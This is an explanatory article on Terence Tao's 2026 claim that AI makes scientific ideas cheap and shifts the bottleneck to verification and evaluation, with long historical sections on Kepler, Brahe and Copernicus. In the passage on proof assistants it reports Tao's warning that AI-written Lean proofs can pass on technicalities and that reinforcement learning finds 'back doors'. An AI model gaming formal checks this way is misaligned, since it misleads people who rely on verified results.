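# Terence Tao's claim that AI makes mathematical ideas cheap and verification the bottleneck

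## What Tao said in March 2026

Terence Tao is a professor of mathematics at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). His speaker biography in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026) lists his fields as harmonic analysis, partial differential equations, combinatorics and number theory. He won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2006. He uses AI systems in his own research and regularly describes in public how well or badly they do. In March 2026 he claimed that with AI, coming up with ideas in science now takes almost no effort, so the difficulty has moved to checking them and judging which ones matter.

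Tao made the claim in *Terence Tao*, an 83-minute episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast released on 20 March 2026. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, had suggested that the astronomer Johannes Kepler found his laws of planetary motion by trying random relationships for twenty years until some of them fitted the data. Patel added that millions of AI systems could do the same in every field, and asked whether such findings were what science lacked.

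Tao said AI had "driven the cost of idea generation down to almost zero", much as the internet had done for communication. He called this amazing but said "it doesn't create abundance by itself". People can now produce thousands of theories for a single scientific problem, but somebody has to verify and evaluate them, and Tao thought science could not do that without changing its structures.

Tao's argument is about the rate at which new theories arrive. Journals and peer review developed partly to keep out amateurs with their own theories of the universe, and this worked while theories arrived slowly. Scientists can debate any one paper and reach a consensus in a few years, but Tao said this stops working with a thousand new theories every day. If each debate takes three years and a thousand begin daily, more than a million are open at any moment.

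Tao gave no measurement for "almost zero" or for the figure of a thousand, which was an illustration. As evidence that reviewers were already overwhelmed, he said that many journals were reporting a flood of AI-generated submissions. He did not attribute the shift to AI alone. Earlier in the conversation, he had doubted that hypotheses were still the bottleneck, citing the growth of large datasets, from which scientists now extract patterns first and then hypotheses.

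Tao had been thinking along these lines for at least a month. On 23 February, on the social network Mastodon, Tao (2026) proposed a toy model of progress in mathematics. On the naive view, progress depends on the number of new ideas. He suggested that the quantity to maximise is a product:

(number of good new ideas) × (signal-to-noise ratio of the idea pool)

The second factor is there because a bad idea can waste more time than it saves. Tao did not define the ratio, so the invented example here uses the share of ideas that are good. A field with 100 ideas, 10 of them good, scores 10 × 0.1 = 1. If AI adds 1,000 ideas, of which 20 are good, the field has three times as many good ideas, but its score falls to 30 × 30/1,100, or about 0.82. (Tripling the good ideas raises the score only if the whole pool grows less than ninefold.) If someone then finds an easy way to throw out 900 of the bad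 ideas, the same 30 good ones score 30 × 30/200 = 4.5. Tao called the model a massive oversimplification, and sorting ideas into good and bad is crude. But the model allows for a worse outcome than the interview's lack of abundance, because adding ideas without a filter can leave a field worse off than before.

### The interview and the automobile thread

Another remark Tao made that week often appears alongside this one. He compared AI with the automobile, which clogged streets meant for pedestrians and horses until planners and lawmakers caught up. The Decoder, an AI news site, opened its report *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* with that comparison, attributed it to something Tao "writes", and then told readers that he "expands on this view" in the conversation with Patel. Someone reading quickly could easily and mistakenly assume that he made both points in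 the interview.

Tao brought up the automobile in a thread of five Mastodon posts, not in the interview. He began the thread on 18 March 2026, two days before the episode appeared. (The first post's number encodes the time of posting, 23:12 UTC.) The thread is about the effect of AI and computer-checked proof on the practice of mathematics, whereas the interview's claim is about science in general.

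According to the rest of The Decoder's headline, AI "shifts the bottleneck to verification". Tao had used two verbs, verify and evaluate, and the headline omits the second, which is important to his claim.

### Proofs, referees and proof assistants

A mathematical proof is a chain of steps that leads from accepted assumptions to the statement being proved, where each step follows from earlier ones by logic alone. For example, any two even numbers can be written as 2m and 2n, where m and n are whole numbers. Their sum is 2(m + n), which is twice a whole number and therefore even. This proves that the sum is even for every pair of even numbers, which checking examples could not do. Research proofs work the same way, but they can run to a hundred pages or more, and mistakes tend to be in the steps that mathematicians leave out because they expect a specialist to fill them in.

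A mathematician with a new proof normally sends it to a journal. An editor finds one or two referees, experts in the area who usually work unpaid, and asks them whether the argument is right and whether the result is interesting enough to print. The answer takes months, sometimes more than a year. Few referees check every line. They focus on the places where that type of argument is likely to fail and trust some of the routine parts.

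That habit is risky with AI-written mathematics. Clumsy writing used to give a referee some hint of where to look for errors. At a UCLA conference in early March, Tao warned that AI can produce arguments that look polished but hide the weak step, according to *Terence Tao* (Nicholson, 2026), a report written for OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

Large language models (LLMs) write these arguments. An LLM learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it produces text, including proofs and computer code, by making such predictions repeatedly. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects each choice. Patel was referring to this setting when he described Kepler as a "high-temperature LLM", meaning one that produces wild guesses as well as safe ones. Generating text this way does not guarantee that each line of a proof follows from the line before.

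Developers can use reinforcement learning to make a model more likely to produce good proofs. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic test scores the attempts, and training makes the model produce more attempts like the high-scoring ones. The test must be one that a computer can run quickly and that the model cannot pass by cheating.

Mathematics has a test of this kind in the proof assistant, a program that checks a proof step by step. Somebody first has to rewrite the statement and its proof in the program's formal language, a job that mathematicians call formalization. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a very small theorem looks like this:

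```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a :=
  Nat.add_comm a b
```

The first line names the theorem and states that a + b equals b + a for any natural numbers a and b. The second line is the proof, which only cites a fact from Lean's library. If someone changes the statement to a + b = a and leaves the proof alone, Lean rejects the proof. Hartnett writes in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* that this checking also lets people split a large problem into small pieces, solve them separately and put them back together, confident that each piece is correct.

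Lean, however, checks only the formal statement, not whether it is the one its author had in mind. In a Mastodon post of 12 February, Tao warned that a Lean certificate can be worthless if an AI system wrote it without supervision from a Lean expert. The proof may use axioms beyond the standard three, or the formal statement may differ slightly from the intended one, letting the proof succeed on a technicality. For example, Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, and 2 − 3 is defined as 0, so a carelessly worded theorem about differences can be true for reasons unrelated to the question. Reinforcement learning increases this danger because, as Tao told Patel, it is very good at finding back doors.

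### Two jobs under one word

People discussing Tao's claim use "verification" for two jobs. One is checking correctness, which in mathematics means establishing that every step of a proof follows. The other is judging whether a correct or plausible idea is new, important and likely to lead anywhere. Referees do both in the same report, which may be why people use one word for both. In the interview, Tao listed verification and validation, and then, as a separate item, working out which ideas move a subject forward and which are dead ends. He said nobody knows how to do this at scale.

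That claim was already too broad about checking correctness in mathematics. Lean can check a thousand proofs a day if somebody supplies them in Lean; the hard part was formalizing them. Tao thinks assessing the worth of ideas is a different matter. Patel asked how anyone would recognise the next great unifying concept, such as the bit in the 1940s, among millions of AI-written papers. Tao answered that a lot of it is the test of time. Deep learning, the approach behind today's LLMs, was a niche area for years before it produced results. Counting in tens is useful mainly because everybody else does it, and computers might have settled on three-valued logic instead of zeros and ones. If an idea's worth depends on what people later build on it, neither a person nor an automatic test can grade it by looking at the idea alone. Tao concluded that reinforcement learning may never work for assessment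 in the way it does for more localised problems.

This is a good argument against a perfect grader, but a weaker one against a useful grader. Editors and grant committees regularly guess which ideas will prove fruitful, and they presumably do better than chance. Tao left room for this too. He suggested that citations and mentions at conferences might be measurable signs of fruitfulness. He also wanted a semi-formal framework in which a computer could help judge whether a conjecture or strategy is plausible, though he called that more of a wish than a plan.

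If checking correctness is the bottleneck in science, easy machine checking should clear the backlog. If assessment is the bottleneck, easy machine checking will leave a growing number of correct results that nobody has judged. The cases from astronomy and from the mathematics of 2026 test correctness and assessment separately, because an idea can pass one test and fail the other. Copernicus's astronomy, for example, was less accurate than the system it eventually replaced. Tao's emphasis shifted during the year, and by September he was calling the identification of a promising problem "the scarce and precious resource" (Tao, 2026).

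### What AI had changed in Tao's own work

Patel also asked Tao what year AI would make him twice as productive. Tao did not accept that productivity is a single quantity. He said the papers he writes now would take him five times longer without AI, but if he wrote a paper like the ones he wrote in 2020, with no extra features, AI would save him little time.

Both can be true because Tao's papers have changed. They contain much more code and many more pictures, since a plot that once took hours now takes minutes. Before, he would have described it in words instead. OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026) mentions a recent example, a paper on the prime factors of consecutive integers, for which he used ChatGPT to make images and code. He also searches the literature more deeply, adds more numerical work, and has an AI agent resize his parentheses. Economists have the same difficulty measuring the gain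 from a fall in prices. The gain looks large on the basket of goods people buy now and small on the basket they bought before. The factor of five is therefore a poor measure of how much faster Tao does mathematics, and it is also only his offhand estimate.

Tao still did the hardest part of a problem with pen and paper. He said AI had made his papers "richer and broader, but not necessarily deeper". He had been less generous in September 2024, when, as Nicholson recounts, working with an earlier OpenAI model felt to him like advising a mediocre graduate student. By March 2026 he thought that AI in mathematics and theoretical physics "saves more time than it wastes", and he liked being able to try "crazier things", because he could hand over the first test of an idea instead of spending hours on it. This is slight evidence against a simple reading of his claim, since AI had also made the first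 round of evaluation faster for some ideas.

Tao found AI tools less helpful on the hardest steps. He told Patel that in papers that reach the top journals, existing methods typically handle about 80% of the problem and the author has to invent something for the rest. AI tools were getting really good at applying the existing methods, often with fewer mistakes than a human makes. When all of those methods failed, the tools could still offer suggestions, but following them up often took him more time than it saved.

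This can be read as a small example of the March claim, in which a suggestion takes no effort to generate and Tao loses an afternoon finding out that it is wrong. But it also supports an objection. If most of the suggestions for the resistant 20% were bad, then good ideas were still scarce there, even though candidates had become easy to produce. A faster way to reject bad suggestions would have saved Tao those afternoons without giving him the missing technique. How far his claim holds for hard problems therefore depends on how often the suggestions include a good idea, and in the interview Tao gives only his impression of that.

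## Kepler's laws and the data that tested them

The claim about cheap ideas grew out of a story. Patel had begun by asking Tao how the German astronomer Johannes Kepler (1571–1630) discovered the laws of planetary motion. In modern terms there are three:

1. Each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. (An ellipse is the set of points whose distances to two fixed points, the foci, add up to a constant.)
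2. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet moves faster when it is nearer the Sun.
3. The square of a planet's period, the time it takes to go round once, is proportional to the cube of its mean distance from the Sun.

Kepler published his first two laws in 1609 in *Astronomia nova* and the third in 1619 in *Harmonice mundi*. Tao, an amateur in astronomy, told the story from memory and got the outline right. Some of the details he got wrong affect how well Kepler's work compares with what an AI system does.

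### The nested solids

In July 1595 Kepler was a 23-year-old teacher in Graz, trying to explain why there were six planets and why their orbits had the sizes they did. His answer was the Platonic solids, the five shapes whose faces are identical regular polygons meeting in the same way at every corner. Six planets leave five gaps, so Kepler put one solid in each gap, with its corners touching the outer planet's sphere and its faces touching the inner planet's sphere.

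Tao told Patel that Kepler fitted a cube between Earth and Mars. *Johannes Kepler* (2008), an entry in the *Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography*, quotes at length from Kepler's own account, in which a dodecahedron fills that gap and the cube sits between Jupiter and Saturn. The entry also gives the numbers Kepler compared, which are the size of the inner orbit if the outer one measures 1,000, allowing for each planet's varying distance from the Sun.

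| Gap | Solid | Kepler's model | From Copernicus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn–Jupiter | cube | 577 | 635 |
| Jupiter–Mars | tetrahedron | 333 | 333 |
| Mars–Earth | dodecahedron | 795 | 757 |
| Earth–Venus | icosahedron | 795 | 794 |
| Venus–Mercury | octahedron | 577 or 707 | 723 |

A cube between Mars and Earth would have given 577 against 757, a clear mismatch. Kepler fudged the second figure for Mercury. The octahedron's inner sphere was 20% too small, so he used a larger sphere that fits the square formed by the octahedron's edges. After that, everything agreed to within about 5% except Jupiter, which was 9% off, and he excused that because Jupiter was so far away. The check took him a few days.

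Tao said the theory later turned out to be off "by 10% or something", which is about right for mean distances. Compared with the modern figures in *Planets and Platonic solids*, the ratios given by the solids are 5% to 18% too small, with an average error of 10%.

But Kepler never gave up the solids. In 1619 he still held that God had taken the number of planets from them, and conceded only that they could not fix the distances exactly. INTERS's *Astronomy and Speculation into the Celestial Harmonies* prints his argument in English. Each planet has a greatest and a least distance from the Sun, so two neighbouring planets can be compared in four ways. The five neighbouring pairs give twenty comparisons, too many for five solids to determine. Better data had shown him that the model was inexact, and he responded by adding musical harmonies to account for what the solids could not. In 1621 he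 reissued his 1596 book with the text unchanged and new footnotes. The discovery of a seventh planet, Uranus, in 1781 finally removed the reason for having exactly five gaps between planets.

### Brahe's observations

The better data came from Tycho Brahe, a Danish nobleman who spent decades measuring the positions of stars and planets without a telescope. Astronomers give such positions as angles. A degree has 60 arcminutes, written 60′, and the full Moon is about 30′ wide.

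Tao said Brahe's data were ten times more precise than any before, which holds for star catalogues. *Astrometric accuracy during the past 2000 years* (Høg, 2017) puts the typical error at 25′ for Ptolemy's second-century catalogue and 20′ for the one Ulugh Beg published in Samarkand in 1437. *Three editions of the Star Catalogue of Tycho Brahe* (Verbunt and van Gent, 2010) compares Brahe's entries with modern satellite positions and finds a typical error of about 2′. About 15% of his entries are off by more than 10′, probably because of errors in calculation or copying. Høg also notes that the observatory of the Landgrave of Hesse in Kassel was just as accurate at the same time. Its catalogue had only 384 stars and did not appear in print until 1666.

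The gain looks smaller in *From Kepler to Ptolemy 18* (2025), part of a blog series on the history of astronomy. It gives the two figures that mattered for Mars: the accuracy available to Ptolemy and Copernicus is usually estimated at 10′, and Brahe's observations rarely erred by more than 4′.

According to Tao, Kepler "just stole the data" and had to fight Brahe's descendants for it. Kepler and the heirs certainly did fight over it. Brahe had guarded his observations jealously during the ten months or less that the two men worked together. When he died in October 1601, the emperor Rudolph II gave Kepler his post within two days and offered the heirs 20,000 talers for the observations, but paid only a few thousand. Because the rest was never paid, Brahe's son-in-law still had a stake in the observations. He threatened to suppress Kepler's book, but settled for writing a preface that warned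 readers about it.

### Eight arcminutes

Kepler began his work on Mars with the traditional model, in which a planet moves on a circle whose centre lies a little away from the Sun. On the far side of the centre is the equant, a point from which the planet would appear to travel round the sky at a constant rate. Ptolemy had put the centre halfway between the other two points. Kepler let the centre lie elsewhere on the line between them and, after at least seventy trials by hand, found a position that gave Mars's direction from the Sun to within 2′. *From Kepler to Ptolemy 26* (2026) calculates that the best position is about five-eighths of the way from the Sun to the equant.

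The model's 2′ error in direction was within the error of the data, so the model would have been good enough if it only had to predict directions. But Kepler also used Mars's latitude, its angle above or below the plane of Earth's orbit, to check the planet's distance from the Sun, and the model gave the wrong distances. To correct them, he had to move the centre back to the halfway point, which made the directions wrong by up to 8′.

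Eight arcminutes is a quarter of the Moon's width, according to the University of Illinois' *New Astronomy (1609)*. Kepler remarked, in a passage quoted on the website Kepler's Discovery, that Ptolemy had not claimed to observe more accurately than 10′. Kepler could therefore have blamed the misfit on the data and kept the circle if he had been using Ptolemy's observations, but it was twice the largest error he had reason to expect in Brahe's. He wrote that the eight minutes "pointed the road to a complete reformation in astronomy", as translated in Case Western Reserve University's *Kepler Applies the Scientific Method*.

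The area law came next, before the ellipse, although Tao mentions them the other way round. Kepler believed that a force from the Sun pushed the planets along and weakened with distance, so that a planet's speed was inversely proportional to its distance. If so, the time a planet spends on a short stretch of its orbit is proportional to its distance there, and the time for a longer stretch is proportional to the sum of all the distances along it. Adding them up was very tedious. Kepler replaced the sum with the area that the line from the Sun sweeps out, knew that this was not strictly legitimate, and found that it worked. (The speed rule is itself exact only at the nearest and farthest points of the orbit.)

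When Kepler applied the area law to Mars on a circular orbit, the 8′ error came back, so he measured the orbit's shape. Mars returns to the same place every 687 days, and by then Earth is somewhere else, so two sightings 687 days apart give two lines that cross at Mars. The points he triangulated this way showed that the orbit bowed inwards from a circle. It is narrower than it is long by less than half a percent. Kepler tried an egg-shaped curve, struggled with it for a long time, and found in early 1605 that the true path ran midway between the egg and the circle.

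Brahe's data were precise enough to rule out the circle, but even then they did not single out the ellipse. *Johannes Kepler* describes another curve, which Kepler called "puffy-cheeked", that also fit the observations to within their accuracy. He rejected it because he had made a mistake in working out its consequences. He became convinced of the ellipse because he could finally derive it from his false theory of how the Sun's magnetism made a planet approach and recede.

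Later observations confirmed the choice. Kepler's tables of 1627 gave the position of Mars to within 10′, while earlier tables had erred by up to 5° (300′). He also used his tables to predict that Mercury would cross the face of the Sun in November 1631. He died a year before the crossing, but Pierre Gassendi observed it from Paris. Kepler's prediction was off by 10′, compared with 5° for tables based on Ptolemy or Copernicus.

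### The third law

Kepler had been looking for a rule connecting periods with distances since 1596, when his first attempt differed from Copernicus's figures by up to 13%. He thought of the right rule on 8 March 1618, rejected it because of a calculation error, and returned to it on 15 May.

The law is easiest to check with Earth's distance and Earth's year as units, because then the square of the period should equal the cube of the distance. Mars takes 1.881 years at a mean distance of 1.524:

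1.881² = 3.538 and 1.524³ = 3.540

Jupiter takes 11.86 years at a distance of 5.203:

11.86² = 140.7 and 5.203³ = 140.9

Kepler's example was Saturn, which has a period of 30 years. The cube root of 30 is a little over 3, and its square is a little over 9, which is roughly Saturn's distance.

In the chapter that INTERS reprints, Kepler calls this law "absolutely certain and exact" and says it fitted so well that at first he thought he was dreaming. Tao suggested that Kepler made less of it than of the other two laws because he sensed that six planets were too few to be sure, but Kepler expresses no such doubt in the chapter.

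Tao also said that Kepler "had no explanation" for his laws, but Kepler did have one, which was wrong. In a textbook of 1620 he argued that a planet's period grows with the length of its path and the amount of matter in it, and shrinks with the strength of the Sun's push and the planet's volume, which determines how much of the push it receives. The path grows in proportion to the distance *a* and the push falls as 1/*a*, so together they give a period proportional to *a*², whereas in his third law it is proportional to *a*^(3/2). To get the right exponent, Kepler assumed that a planet's density falls as 1/√*a*, for which he had very little evidence. If the exponent had been different, he could have chosen other densities to explain it equally well.

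Isaac Newton's 1687 explanation allowed no such freedom. A planet on a circle of radius *a* with period *T* has an acceleration towards the Sun proportional to *a*/*T*². If *T*² is proportional to *a*³, the acceleration is proportional to 1/*a*², so the Sun's pull must weaken with the square of the distance. The same rule also has to account for the Moon's motion and for falling objects on Earth, and it accounts for both.

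### A rule that failed at the ninth body

Tao contrasted the third law with a rule he credited to Johann Bode, who made it famous. Another German astronomer, Johann Titius, had published it first, in 1766. The rule starts with the numbers 0, 3, 6, 12, 24 and so on, doubling each time after the 3. Adding 4 to each number and dividing by 10 gives results close to the planets' distances from the Sun, again with Earth's as 1.

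| Body | Rule | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres (found 1801) | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.55 |
| Uranus (found 1781) | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Neptune (found 1846) | 38.8 | 30.1 |

When Titius wrote, astronomers knew of six planets and of nothing at 2.8 astronomical units, where his rule predicted one. William Herschel then found Uranus within about 2% of the predicted distance, and twenty years later astronomers found Ceres, the largest asteroid, in the gap. The rule had passed two tests on objects that nobody knew about when Titius proposed it. But it overestimates Neptune's distance by 29%. Kepler's third law still holds for Neptune. The square of its period of 164.8 years is 27,159, and the cube of its distance of 30.07 astronomical units is 27,189.

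Tao concluded that Kepler had been "quite lucky" that six data points led him to a true law. This somewhat understates Kepler's evidence. With distances and periods measured relative to Earth's, his third law has one adjustable number, the exponent, and the same value fits all five other planets to within a fraction of a percent. The Titius–Bode rule has three adjustable numbers (the 4, the 3 and the doubling) and still misses Mars and Saturn by about 5%. It also makes an exception for Mercury, using 0 where halving 3 would give 1.5. A careful statistician in 1770 could therefore have trusted Kepler's third law more than the Titius–Bode rule.

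Still, that statistician could not have been sure, because the strength of a fit as evidence also depends on how many formulas people tried before finding it. Suppose a wrong formula has a one-in-a-thousand chance of closely matching six planets. A match is then good evidence if someone tried only one formula, but someone who tries ten thousand should expect about ten wrong ones to match. Telling those from a true law requires a new planet or an independent reason for the formula. Faster guessing therefore makes a good fit weaker evidence unless the supply of data grows too, and in this case there was no seventh data point until Herschel discovered another planet with his telescope.

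Computers now do this kind of guessing routinely. The software in *Unsupervised Symbolic Anomaly Detection* (2026) recovered the third law from a table of 13 planets and dwarf planets without being given the law. *Kozax* (de Vries, Keemink and van Gerven, 2025) included both the third law and Bode's law among the test problems for a program that recombines high-scoring formulas in each generation. Both tests used the same settings, 1,000 candidates over 100 generations. The program keeps the best formula at each level of complexity, so it can keep a coincidence that is simple and accurate.

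### Was Kepler a "high-temperature LLM"?

The comparison is Patel's, although a headline on the news site Hvylya attributed it to Tao. An LLM assigns a score to every word that could come next, divides the scores by the temperature, and turns the results into probabilities. If "circle" scores 2 and "oval" scores 0, then at temperature 1 the model picks "circle" about seven times as often as "oval". At temperature 4, it picks "circle" only 1.6 times as often as "oval". The wild guesses Patel had in mind were Kepler's musical notes, solids and astrology.

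Tao agreed that Kepler went through many ideas and probably left some failures unpublished. But he said guessing "has to be matched by an equal amount of verification, otherwise it's slop", and that Brahe deserves celebrating too. "Equal" cannot be exact, since the solids took Kepler one summer to think of and a few days to compare with Copernicus's numbers, whereas testing the orbit of Mars took decades of observing by Brahe and then years of arithmetic by Kepler.

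Patel's picture of random guessing fits Kepler's work on the solids and the harmonies best, and describes his work on Mars poorly. The third law appears in a book about the music of the planets, and Kepler reports several false starts before he thought of the solids. But by 1596 he was already arguing that the Sun must drive the planets, and he chose what to try next based on this belief. It led him to measure Mars's position from the Sun itself, rather than from the centre of Earth's orbit as earlier astronomers had. *From Kepler to Ptolemy 25* (2026) explains that it also made him suspect the accepted theory of Earth's motion. For the same reason, he refused to settle for a model that predicted directions well but distances badly. His former teacher Michael Maestlin thought this approach was a mistake, and told him in 1616 to leave physical causes out of astronomy.

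Historians have found that Kepler carefully wrote and rewrote *Astronomia nova* as an argument. He put the failed circular model first, though his doubts about Earth's orbit came earlier, so that readers would see he had given tradition a fair chance. The book reads like a diary of his failures, which is partly why he seems to have worked by blind trial and error.

Patel's forecast could still be right, since a machine might find by random search what Kepler found by reasoning. Panchekha tested a version of it in *Can LLMs accelerate science?* He simulated thirty years of observations of the Sun and a Mars-like planet, about ten times more precise than Brahe's, and gave them to ChatGPT Pro as readings from a "nanocircuit" so that it could not recall the answer. After 67 minutes it had considered a model equivalent to circles around the Sun, but it never got to ellipses for the planets. This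 was a single run, and newer models have since overtaken the one he used. Panchekha also admits that he may have made the task too hard by hiding that the readings were angles on a sphere.

Other experiments suggest that the constraints on a search matter as much as its size. The model in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) learned to predict simulated orbits almost perfectly, but when the researchers probed it for a law of gravity, they got a different law from each slice of the data. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), when the model could use a hundred past positions, its internal values tracked the dimensions of the orbital ellipse, as in Kepler's laws. When it was limited to two, it could not fit a whole orbit, and its internal values tracked the gravitational force instead.

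## Copernicus's theory and how to judge an idea early

Kepler took the idea that the planets circle the Sun from Nicolaus Copernicus, who had published it in 1543. Tao used Copernicus to show why a good new idea can be hard to recognise. He told Patel that Copernicus's theory was "a lot simpler but much less accurate" than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one, which astronomers had been adjusting for a thousand years. He said the Sun-centred theory became the more accurate of the two only with Kepler's work. If so, anyone who judged the two theories by their predictions in the sixteenth century would have kept the wrong one.

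Many people tell the story this way. It is wrong about accuracy, and right about simplicity only in one sense of the word.

### How accurate the two theories were

Sixteenth-century astronomers located planets using an ephemeris, a table of predicted positions. The historian of astronomy Owen Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, compared several of these tables with modern calculations of the planets' actual positions. Johannes Stoeffler had based his on Ptolemy, and Johannes Stadius was the first to base a major ephemeris on Copernicus. Gingerich found that the errors were about as large after Copernicus as before. Errors for Mars sometimes reached 5° in the Ptolemaic tables, ten times the width of the full Moon, and about the same in the Copernican tables.

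Brahe made the same comparison with his own observations, on and off, from 1564 to 1601. Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* collects the results from his notebooks. These are the figures for longitude, a planet's position along the zodiac:

| Body | Comparisons | Ptolemy closer | Copernicus closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 73 | 54 | 15 |
| Moon | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Mercury | 32 | 11 | 20 |
| Venus | 30 | 19 | 11 |
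| Mars | 59 | 7 | 51 |
| Jupiter | 43 | 7 | 35 |
| Saturn | 46 | 16 | 30 |

Copernicus was closer in 172 of the 301 cases and Ptolemy in 122, with 7 ties. For latitude, Ptolemy was closer in 118 cases and Copernicus in 76. These counts are a rough measure, because Brahe often observed a planet many times in one season, so the same error in the tables was counted repeatedly. They also don't show how much closer each was. For Saturn, the typical margin was 3′ when Ptolemy was closer and about 2° when Copernicus was.

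Inference concludes that astronomers had a purely observational reason to prefer Copernicus. The latitudes count against that conclusion, and so does the age of the tables. Most Ptolemaic predictions came from the thirteenth-century Alfonsine tables, so some of Copernicus's advantage may come from newer numbers rather than from putting the Sun at the center. The historian Thomas Kuhn made a similar distinction in 1957, judging the Copernican tables better but the underlying mathematics no more accurate.

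Overall, the two theories were about equally accurate, though Copernicus's was better for the longitudes of the outer planets. Tao is wrong to call it "much less accurate", but he is right about Kepler, whose tables cut the worst errors for Mars from about 5° to 10′.

Few people could check which theory made better predictions. In August 1593, the Ptolemaic tables placed Mars more than 5° ahead of its true position, and the Copernican tables placed it more than 4° behind. Errors of this kind recurred every 32 years, and Gingerich remarks in a later paper that apparently nobody had noticed them for centuries.

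### In what sense Copernicus was simpler

Popular histories say that Copernicus replaced about 80 circles with 34. Gingerich calls this a myth. The 34 comes from an early sketch by Copernicus, whose finished system has 18 circles that determine longitude, compared with 15 in Ptolemy's. Gingerich also recalculated the Alfonsine tables and found that they use Ptolemy's original scheme with nearly all of his numbers, so the "increasingly complicated ad hoc fixes" that Tao mentioned seem never to have existed.

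Copernicus did simplify astronomy by connecting facts that Ptolemy had to account for separately for each planet. Mars normally drifts eastwards against the stars, but about every two years it stops, moves backwards for some weeks and then turns eastwards again. Ptolemy produced this loop with an epicycle, a small circle that carries the planet while the circle's centre travels round the Earth. In Copernicus's theory, Mars only appears to go backwards, because the Earth is overtaking it.

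The Earth overtakes an outer planet by passing between it and the Sun, so the planet must appear to move backwards when it is opposite the Sun in the sky, as Mars, Jupiter and Saturn all do. If a planet takes *T* years to orbit the Sun, the Earth gains 1 − 1/*T* laps on it each year and overtakes it every 1/(1 − 1/*T*) years. That comes to 2.14 years for Mars, 1.09 for Jupiter and 1.04 for Saturn, so Saturn should appear to reverse most often of the three, as it does.

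Copernicus's theory also fixes the planets' relative distances from the Sun. Venus never appears more than about 46° from the Sun. At that angle, the line of sight just touches Venus's orbit, so the orbit's radius is sin 46° = 0.72 of the Earth's. In Ptolemy's theory, the same angle gives only the ratio between Venus's own two circles, and he could have doubled the size of both without changing where Venus was predicted to appear. Gingerich calls this linking of the orbits a profound simplification. It also made Kepler's third law possible, which relates the planets' periods to their distances.

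Crupi (2023), in *The case of early Copernicanism*, argues that such facts were good evidence for Copernicus from the start, even though astronomers already knew them. By his test, a fact strongly supports a theory if it follows from the theory together with an independent observation, but not from the theory alone. He finds nine facts that support the core of Copernicus's theory in this way. None of them follows from the core of Ptolemy's theory without extra assumptions chosen to fit them. Crupi compares the test to cross-validation, in which statisticians fit a model to part of the data and check it on the rest.

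The weak point in Crupi's argument is its treatment of Brahe's 1588 system, in which the Sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. Crupi considers it a minor variant of Ptolemy's system because the planets trace the same paths around the Earth in both. But if the planets circle the Sun, Crupi's nine facts follow whether or not the Earth moves. The facts are good evidence against Ptolemy's arrangement, but they don't help to choose between Copernicus and Brahe.

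### The missing parallax

Observations of the stars seemed to settle that choice in Brahe's favour. If the Earth circles the Sun, it is on opposite sides of its orbit in January and July, and nearby stars should shift against distant ones, as a finger does when you look at it with each eye in turn. Nobody could see this shift, called parallax. Greek critics had already raised the same objection against Aristarchus, who proposed a Sun-centred system in the third century BC. The correct answer was that the stars are too far away for the shift to show.

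That answer looked implausible when astronomers worked out the distances it required. If a shift of up to 2′, the typical error in Brahe's star catalogue, could have escaped notice, the Earth's orbit would look at most 2′ wide from the stars. The stars would then be at least 3,400 times as far away as the Sun and about 360 times as far as Saturn. Brahe's system placed them just beyond Saturn.

The sizes of the stars were a worse problem. To the naked eye, each star seems to have a small width. If a star looks 2′ wide at a distance where the Earth's whole orbit would also look 2′ wide, the star must be as wide as the orbit. *The Case Against Copernicus* (Danielson and Graney, 2014) describes how Brahe worked this out and called such stars absurd. The Copernican Christoph Rothmann could only reply that an infinite God might make stars as large as he liked. The widths are an illusion produced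 when light passes through the pupil of an eye or the opening of a telescope, but nobody had a full theory of this until the 1830s.

Friedrich Bessel measured a star's parallax in 1838. The star, 61 Cygni, moves by about two thirds of an arcsecond from side to side, nearly 200 times less than Brahe's 2′. Astronomers did not wait for this measurement to accept that the Earth moves. No more than a dozen serious ones accepted it in 1600, according to Danielson and Graney, but a growing majority did by the 1670s. Newton's physics then explained how the Earth could move and was incompatible with Brahe's system. The case shows that good scientists can reject a correct theory for good reasons, and that they can accept one before the most obvious test succeeds.

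### The argument about AI

Tao's and Patel's remarks on Copernicus add up to an argument about training AI systems to judge ideas:

1. Reinforcement learning needs a score that a computer can work out soon after an idea appears.
2. For a theory of the planets, the natural score is how accurately it predicts their positions.
3. Copernicus's theory scored worse than Ptolemy's until Kepler repaired it.
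4. It was still the better theory, because Kepler and Newton could build on it and nobody could have built the same things on Ptolemy's.
5. A system trained on predictive accuracy would therefore have learned to reject it, and no score available in 1543 could have included what Kepler and Newton did later.

If the argument holds, it supports Tao's doubt that reinforcement learning can train a system to judge ideas.

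The historical evidence undermines the claim that Copernicus's theory scored worse than Ptolemy's, but the argument can be made with Brahe's system instead. Brahe and Copernicus made the same predictions for the planets, so a model trained on those predictions would have had no basis for choosing between them. With the stars included, Brahe's system would have scored higher for more than a century. Adding agreement with accepted physics to the score would not have helped Copernicus. Scholars then believed that heavy objects naturally come to rest, and Brahe called the Earth a "hulking, lazy body" unfit for motion. Tao said progress often comes from deleting an assumption like this one, and a score that includes the assumption will be lower for any idea that drops it.

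Deep learning fits the same pattern. It was a niche subject for years, and researchers disputed whether a machine could get answers entirely from training on data, with no reasoning from first principles. If they had judged the approach by its early results, as one would judge Copernicus by his tables, they might have dropped it.

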